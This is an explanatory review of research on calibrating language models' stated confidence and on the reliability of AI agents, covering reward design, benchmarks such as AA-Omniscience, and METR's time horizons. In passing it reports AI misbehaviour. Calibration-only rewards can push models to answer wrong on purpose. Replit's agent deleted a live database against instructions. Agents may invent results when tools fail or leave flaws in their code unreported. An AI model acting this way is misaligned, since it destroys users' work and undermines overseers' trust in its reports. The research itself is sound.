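The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01.

It isn't obvious that a model trained this way will still try to be right. It might give answers that are sure to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

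**p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²**

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when q equals p, so the model should report its confidence honestly. An honest report earns p² on average, which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, and one that is certain to be wrong earns nothing.

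Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an honest report earns −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for the 70% answer, −0.16 for the 20% answer and 0 for a deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods rewarded calibration alone and so gave models an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is negative when p is below about 65%, so on hard questions the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and state 0% confidence, which earns 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can't exceed 1, the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove a similar result for other bounded rules.

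The formula does weaken the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. Under the standard reward, each improvement would add 0.10. The proof establishes which policy earns the most, but whether training finds that policy has to be tested experimentally.

### What the added term changed

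Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had only been pretrained, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question but left out one or both of the necessary ones in two-thirds of cases. The table compares RLCR with the standard reward on these questions and on six other tests of trivia, maths, science and common sense. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the standard model's answers are right.

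| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests accuracy | Other tests ECE | Other tests AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Standard reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

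The standard reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA but left its confidence uninformative. Its calibration error equaled its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures. Training with RLCR instead lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and made the model's confidence informative.

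Most of this improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the standard model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Leaving out the analysis shortened its average reply from 249 tokens to 113, close to the standard model's 92.

On maths, RLCR lost its advantage over a classifier. Both had a calibration error of 0.10, but RLCR's AUROC was 0.67, compared with the classifier's 0.78. Damani and colleagues then added a warm-up stage in which the model learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but reduced its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. They suspect that the model lost earlier abilities while learning the new style.

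Better confidence estimates can also improve accuracy by making test-time compute more useful. When the RLCR model answered a question several times, a vote weighted by stated confidence chose the right answer more often than a simple majority vote did.

### Training for every threshold at once

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward from the threshold rule. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t. Software submits the model's answer when the model's stated confidence q exceeds t, and abstains otherwise. The developer doesn't know which t a user will want, so they average the score over all values of t from 0 to 1.

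Thresholds below q make up a share q of the range. For these the system answers and earns c, which contributes qc to the average. For thresholds above q it abstains and earns t. Adding up t from q to 1 contributes (1 − q²)/2. The total is

**qc + (1 − q²)/2 = ½[1 + 2qc − q²] = ½[1 + c − (q − c)²]**

The last step works because c is 0 or 1, so c² equals c. Apart from the added constant and the factor of one half, this is the reward in RLCR, so maximising either leads to the same policy. At 80% confidence, the reward averaged across all thresholds is 0.98 for a right answer and 0.18 for a wrong one.

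A developer who expects mostly very strict or very relaxed users can give more weight to the thresholds those users would set. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the resulting reward resembled the logarithmic score, but with a capped penalty. It reduced errors more at strict thresholds, but weighting all thresholds equally gave the best overall mix of calibration and discrimination on two maths competitions.

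### A small model against much larger ones

Small models might recognise their limits more easily than large ones. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

Wu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems with the averaged reward. They then compared it with much larger models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. They prompted the larger models to state a confidence but did not train them to do so. The formula above also allows a comparison that counts both knowledge and self-assessment, because averaging it over all questions gives

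**average score over all thresholds = ½(1 + accuracy − Brier score)**

The score columns apply this formula to their results. Abstaining on every question would score 0.50.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME AUROC | BeyondAIME score | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.74 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.699 | 0.58 | 54.5% | 0.556 | 0.55 |
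| Qwen3 4B, original | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.35 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.62 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.36 |

On the maths problems, the trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than either larger model. Its overall score was higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Gemini solved 15 more problems per 100. Training on confidence can therefore make up for a substantial gap in ability when every threshold matters equally. GPT-5 still scored much higher than the trained model because it solved so many more problems.

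The paper's main comparison is less favourable to GPT-5. It measures how much a model's ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model may abstain, compared with when it answers every question. On a log scale, the ratio improved by 0.80 for the trained model and by 0.21 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model only with itself, so it leaves out most of what GPT-5 gains from knowing more.

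The small model was at least as accurate as one trained on the standard reward, which solved 36.1% of the problems. Wu and colleagues also tested the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. They used its prediction at the end of an answer as a confidence score, which required no extra text. On BeyondAIME, this score had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the stated confidence.

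In a further experiment, the model stated a confidence for each step of a solution, so that a reader could see which step to check. The researchers had to combine these into one confidence for training, because they knew only whether the final answer was right. Multiplying them works poorly because the total can be low without any single step looking doubtful. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution, which may be about right for a bad solution but doesn't show where the error is. With the lowest step confidence as the total, the model can give a solution a low confidence only by marking at least one step as weak. This method gave an AUROC of 0.79 for individual steps, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 for the original model.

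The critic couldn't do this because its estimate fell when the model detected a contradiction, rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

### Training on the model's own consistency

The methods above compare stated confidence with the truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes a method, called RLMF, that mainly compares it with how consistently the model gives the same answer. The aim is faithful uncertainty. If a model makes the same claim in about 60% of its attempts, it should state a confidence of about 60%. The method works as follows:

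1. Supervised examples teach the model to attach a confidence to every sentence.
2. The model writes several replies to each training question, and agreement among them gives an estimate of its internal confidence in each sentence.
3. A reply earns its main reward for stating confidences close to these estimates. Smaller components of the score cover right answers, calibration against the truth and correct formatting.
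4. The model then predicts what share of its stated confidences were close enough. An accurate prediction strengthens the training signal from replies that were already more faithful than average.
5. A second language model can rewrite the numbers as natural hedges, such as "probably", to suit a particular reader.

The fourth step is the new one. It multiplies a reply's lead over the average by

**2 − (predicted share − actual share)²**

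If the model predicts that 90% of its confidences are faithful but only 50% are, the multiplier is 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Even a large misjudgement therefore reduces the signal by only 8%.

The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, including maths and science, scoring faithfulness from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 with the full method, and to 0.77 without the fourth step. Qwen3 8B improved from 0.54 to 0.83 with the full method, but scored only 0.51 without the fourth step. When prompted to reflect on their uncertainty, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

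The benefit of the fourth step ranges from 9% in Llama to 63% in Qwen, which is surprising for such a small adjustment. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because the researchers report the best settings they found for each experiment. The choice of training questions also mattered. The researchers took half from the questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest and half from those on which it gave itself the lowest ratings. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

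A model's stated confidence can be faithful but inaccurate. For example, a model that repeats a misconception in every attempt is faithful when it states 100%. Llama had a better Brier score when trained without the fourth step than with the full method (0.20 versus 0.26), even though its stated confidences were less faithful. The researchers describe this as a known conflict between faithfulness and accuracy. RLMF helps readers see where a model is uncertain, but it cannot make the model uncertain about an error it always makes.

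### Whether the training transfers to new subjects

The self-assessment that Wu and colleagues' model learned from maths transferred only partly to SimpleQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 without any training on factual questions, so it learned something general about when it was likely to be wrong. But it got 94% of the questions wrong, and with a threshold of 50% it would have declined only about half of all the questions. Its average score over all thresholds was 0.36, lower than the 0.50 it would have scored by always abstaining.

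Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration error on this test as comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The figures are 0.46, 0.45 and 0.31 respectively, all poor. The result also counts against the Māori argument, because this small model knew almost none of the answers, which should have made its limits easy to recognise, yet it was still confident about half the time. The critic transferred even less well, with a calibration error of 0.67.

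In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the training subject affected how well RLCR transferred. Training on HotpotQA raised AUROC on other tests from 0.54 to 0.68, while training on maths raised it only from 0.53 to 0.60. One possible reason is that the HotpotQA questions often lacked necessary information, so the model practised noticing when something was missing. Maths questions usually contain all the information needed.

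Damani and colleagues also asked the HotpotQA-trained model the same question repeatedly and added up its confidences in the different answers it gave. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tests, where the model could be highly confident in contradictory answers.

RLMF transferred better by its own measure. After training on trivia alone, both models scored above 0.80 for faithfulness on all ten datasets. Its target may transfer more easily because a model can in principle estimate how much its own answers would vary on any subject. Predicting whether an answer is true also depends on how often such answers are right, which differs by subject.

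## Self-assessment in multi-step tasks and tool use

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a search engine, a code editor or a customer database. An error in one step can undermine every step that depends on it. More capable models make fewer errors, and good self-assessment lets an agent catch an error before building on it.

### How errors compound

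Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Then

**chance of completing n steps = p<sup>n</sup>**

An agent with 99% reliability per step completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

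**number of steps = ln s / ln p**

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that the compounding of errors, which critics often cite as a weakness of language models, also magnifies small improvements. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a single-step score but makes the feasible task ten times as long. Scaling can therefore be worth its cost even when short tests seem to show diminishing returns.

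Self-assessment can have the same effect. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors as it goes, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step. As with revising single answers, though, the check must not spoil too many correct steps. This agent makes only about one error in 100 steps, so spoiling one correct step in those 100 would cancel the gain.

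### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Steps in real tasks aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They checked each addition against the model's own previous total, so an early error did not automatically make every later turn wrong.

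The models first answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. Taking a majority vote among several attempts by a smaller model did not reproduce this gain.

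Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Two causes emerged:

- **Length.** Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame this.
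- **Earlier mistakes.** The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. The largest models remained vulnerable to this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning makes early detection more valuable than the compounding formula implies, because removing one error also lowers the chance of later ones.

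Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may not reflect better self-assessment, because the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. They may have ignored their errors rather than recognised them. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that did not reason, while telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

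Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% reliability per step and Gemini's to 99.8%, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect.

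These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task that a short program could do perfectly. Real tasks also involve choosing the steps, and agents can undo some mistakes, which the main measure here does not count in their favor. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including web shopping and general assistance.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

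*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI research organisation METR, defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length it is expected to complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

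Claude Opus 4.6 led on this measure in March 2026. That month, in a note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) recalculated the model's horizons under different assumptions. The 80% figures in the first and third rows below are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
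| Without publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min | 51 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Both adjusted and without public tasks | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The 50% horizon is between about four and ten times the 80% horizon. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, compounding alone would make it only about three times as long, as in the table of steps above. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the remainder.

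Self-assessment could improve reliability when results follow this pattern. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third, which would give it a 50% success rate overall. If it could recognise and decline the tasks it always failed, it would succeed on 75% of those it accepted, even with no gain in ability.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. But in a January essay on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that the two figures are not independent, because both come from one curve with two parameters. As a result, a model that improves on hard tasks can appear to get worse at the 80% level. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

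According to the same essay, some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending the standard curve for Opus 4.6 to that level gives a horizon of about one minute, and the curve that counts every short task as a success gives about eight minutes, but neither estimate is usable. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

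Estimates for the longest tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, 31 took eight hours or more, but people had completed only 5 of those under timed conditions. METR now considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. A forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% figures are about ten times too high, because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies between tasks. METR's own alternative curves mostly raise the 80% figures, by up to a factor of two. There is therefore good evidence that the gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

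### Whether agents can predict their own success

An agent that starts a task it can't finish wastes time and may do damage, so it needs to predict whether it will succeed before it begins. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks in a separate step. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could solve the whole task before giving its estimate.

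Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, but several ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

A second experiment tied the forecasts to money by offering models nine programming contracts in a row, which they could accept or decline. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed. Models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

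GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident, kept accepting nearly as many contracts and earned about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. From the start, it had some ability to tell which contracts it was more likely to complete. That ability did not improve, but it was of little use while the model accepted almost everything. A model that accepts half the contracts and completes 65% of those, for example, earns 15 cents per contract offered.

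With equal gains and losses, the threshold rule is to accept when the chance of success is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the main fault was in the estimates. In some of the abstention experiments, by contrast, models seemed to detect a problem but answered anyway.

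In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, even as they learned more about the task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first helped them rank these tasks above the ones they would fail, but it then rose gradually on the failures too. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first step.

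Reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models did better when judging their confidence in answers to questions, but that benefit may not carry over to long tasks. The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later models may differ.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

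*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as refunding an airline ticket. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time.

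Their overall reliability score averages three parts:

- **Consistency** is how similar the outcomes, actions and costs are across repeated runs.
- **Robustness** is the share of an agent's normal accuracy that survives the changes in wording, format and tools.
- **Predictability** is 1 minus the Brier score of the confidence that the agent states after finishing.

They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

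Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

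Outcome consistency was low for every model. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run will almost always succeed at least once in five runs, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. On a benchmark that reports average accuracy, this agent gets the same score as one that always completes the same 80% of tasks. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because a company can learn which tasks not to give it.

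The consistency measure partly explains the slow progress, however. For each task it is

**(2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²**

This consistency measure equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. If an agent improves from one success in five to three in five, its consistency on that task falls from 0.36 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the improved agent. Models that are starting to solve hard tasks will therefore often look less consistent. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to approach a task.

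Faulty tests also distort the results. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gets the task right looks overconfident. Calibration improved markedly once the researchers removed these tasks. Similar faults could inflate the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured.

Rabanser and colleagues' finding is compatible with METR's. METR measures how long a task agents can complete at a given success rate, and that length has grown rapidly at both 50% and 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently and predictably an agent performs on a fixed set of tasks. Agents can dependably do longer tasks than before and still be erratic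 on tasks near the limit of their ability, which is where people will keep trying to use them.

### When to search, what to trust and when to ask

An agent's confidence can also guide its next action. Take the invented models A and B from the section on calibration. Both are right on 60 of 100 questions, but only B can tell its 50 confident answers (90% right) from its 50 doubtful ones (30% right). Suppose a search gives the right answer 85% of the time on any question. The expected results are:

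| Policy | Searches | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Either model never searches | 0 | 60 |
| Either model always searches | 100 | 85 |
| A searches on 50 questions at random | 50 | 72.5 |
| B searches on its 50 doubtful questions | 50 | 87.5 |

B does better when it searches half the time than when it always searches, because its confident answers are more reliable than the search results. A has no way to choose which questions to look up.

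The same reasoning gives a rule. Let p be the chance that the model's own answer is right, r the chance after a search, L the penalty for an error and c the cost of searching, all on a scale where a right answer earns 1 point. Searching is worthwhile when

**(r − p) × (1 + L) > c**

With r at 85%, a penalty of 1 and a deduction of 0.1 for searching, the model should search whenever p is below 80%. If p is actually 60% but the model estimates it at 90%, it will skip the search and lose an average of 0.4 points per question. Ni and colleagues (2024), whom Barkan and colleagues cite, likewise conclude that reducing a model's overconfidence helps it use retrieval.

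An agent still needs to assess itself after a search, since r can still be too low to justify an answer. Even with web search, the models that Fan and colleagues tested made many unsupported claims. A tool can also fail without the agent treating it as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research assistant whose search service returns an error. A good agent tries again or uses another service, then reports any source it couldn't reach, rather than concluding that no results exist or making up the page's contents.

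When a source contradicts the model, the right response depends on how reliable each of them is. Suppose the model's memory is right 90% of the time on such questions and a web page is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the page is right with a probability of

**(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 68%**

If a page that is right only 70% of the time contradicts the model's answer, the page has a 21% chance of being correct, and the model should keep its own answer. If the model wrongly believes its memory is 99% reliable, it will give the better page only a 16% chance of being correct and reject it. Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that models also make the opposite mistake of trusting a false page over a correct memory.

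An agent should ask a person before acting when the expected harm of acting outweighs the interruption. If restoring a wrongly deleted database takes eight hours and asking takes two minutes, the agent should ask unless its chance of error is below about 0.4%. No experiment described here shows that an agent can estimate its own chance of error that precisely. For actions that are hard to undo, always requiring approval is safer than relying on the agent's confidence. Software should enforce that requirement, because instructions may not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

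An agent that needs fewer interventions doesn't always save people work. METR points out that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each one may take longer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether anyone reviews its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a programmer who checks its code, but not a suitable replacement for a customer-service worker whose decisions take effect immediately.

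### Flaws that models report in their own code

A programmer reviewing an agent's work would save time if the agent pointed out the weak parts. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, is around four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code without mentioning them. Anthropic also says that early testers found the model more likely to flag uncertainty about its work. ActuIA's news article *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that the fourfold figure is self-reported.

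How much a fourfold reduction in unreported flaws helps depends on what share went unreported before. Suppose an agent introduces a flaw in 1% of its steps, and someone fixes every flaw it reports. If the unreported share drops from 40% to 10%, the agent's chance of completing 100 steps with no unreported flaw rises from 67% to 90%. If the share drops from 4% to 1%, the chance rises only from 96% to 99%.

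The ratio also leaves out false warnings, so a model could get a perfect result by describing every function it wrote as possibly faulty.

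## Whether to put knowledge or self-assessment first

Yona and colleagues make the fullest case for putting self-assessment first in their paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It is a position paper, so it argues mainly from other researchers' results. The argument has four steps:

1. Models without search have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, with little improvement in telling what they know from what they don't.
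2. Telling these apart is inherently hard, so no confidence signal will do it perfectly.
3. If a model can only answer or abstain, it can therefore eliminate errors only by withholding many right answers.
4. Models should instead express faithful uncertainty, using wording whose degree of doubt matches their internal uncertainty.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The first step is a claim about recent history, and AA-Omniscience tests it well because it measures knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson and colleagues used a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The program reworded or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, it reworded "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the questions were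 hard enough.

Models answer from memory, and a grading model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. If the right heating value for coal coke is 24.8, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, can also be written as

**net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)**

GPT-5.5, for instance, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which gives a score of 57 − 0.86 × 43 = 20. Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and score determine the third.

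No single figure is enough to judge a model. A model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models in the first ranking. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in the September 2026 ranking by Jackson and colleagues.

### Whether the gains came from knowledge

The table shows results for three companies' models on the original version of the test. The last column and the figures with an asterisk are calculated from the other numbers. For Gemini 3 Pro, these calculated figures are limits, because its net score was not among the top three in April and so cannot have been above 20. All figures except the net score are percentages.

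| Model | Ranking | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39 | 81 | −10* | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57 | 86 | 20 | 37 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36 | 49* | 5 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 46* | 36 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67 | 73* | 43 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Apr 2026 | 56 | 79 or more* | 20 or less* | 35 or more |
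| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apr 2026 | 55* | 50 | 33 | 22 |

OpenAI's models fit the claim well. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell by a quarter even though the hallucination rate rose slightly, so the whole improvement came from greater knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) likewise attributes most of the 14-point gain in net score over GPT-5.4 to knowledge.

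Anthropic's record is mixed. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Opus 4.7, wrong answers fell by about 12 per 100 questions. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 49%, the drop would have been only about 5, so more than half of the improvement came from guessing less. Claude Fable 5.1 then answered far more questions correctly than Opus 4.7, but its hallucination rate was about twice as high, and it gave more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that an August update to its grading raised scores slightly, but the change is too small to explain this difference.

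Google's models are a counterexample. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, but the newer model gave at least 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining more often, without choosing any better which questions to decline. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined the extra questions at random, it would have lost about 8 right answers per 100, but it lost only about one. Either it chose well or it had learned enough new facts to make up the loss.

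The claim that most gains came from knowledge is therefore true of OpenAI's models in this period but not of every developer's. It is also weak evidence of how much self-assessment could improve, since developers may have made less progress on it because they put less effort into it.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with v1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on v1.1 as a result, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions averaged only 0.2 points below those on the private ones, so there is little sign that training on the public questions gave models an advantage.

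As of 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers on v1.1, and the top model was again one that guessed often. Its scores imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score with about 59% of its answers right.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not in the top three, so its accuracy was at most about 49%. At that accuracy, it would give roughly 10 fewer right answers than Carbon per 100 questions and 2 or 3 fewer wrong ones. Argon would be the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

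### Size, accuracy and guessing in open models

Open models allow a more direct test of scale because their developers publish parameter counts. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two Nvidia models, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and the 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super, each had a better net score than models of similar or larger size. General ability also predicted performance on this test poorly. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad set of other tests but poorly on this one, whereas the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

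This is good evidence that greater size doesn't make models guess less, but the hallucination rate is an awkward measure for comparing models that know different amounts. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, for a rate of 50%. If a larger version learns the answers to the 20 questions the first model declined, and nothing else changes, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Its rate is 100%, although it makes no more errors and is plainly the better model. If it instead learned the answers to the 20 questions the first model got wrong, its rate would be 0%. The rate can therefore stay flat across sizes even when larger models are better.

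### Whether telling known from unknown is inherently hard

Yona and colleagues support the second step partly with theorems. Some use Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can predict for every program whether it will eventually stop, to show that no computable model can answer everything correctly. Another, by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), shows that pushing errors below a certain level drastically reduces the variety of a model's output. These results show that a model must sometimes be wrong or stay silent, but not how well it can choose when to stay silent. The argument also depends on that ability being limited, and the only evidence for this is experimental.

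That evidence is the range of published AUROCs mentioned earlier, mostly 0.70 to 0.85. Yona and colleagues cite three main results:

- Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task in the study by Farquhar and colleagues.
- GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, according to Savage and colleagues (2025).
- GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, according to Kang and colleagues (2025). This is the closest of the three to a test of rare facts.

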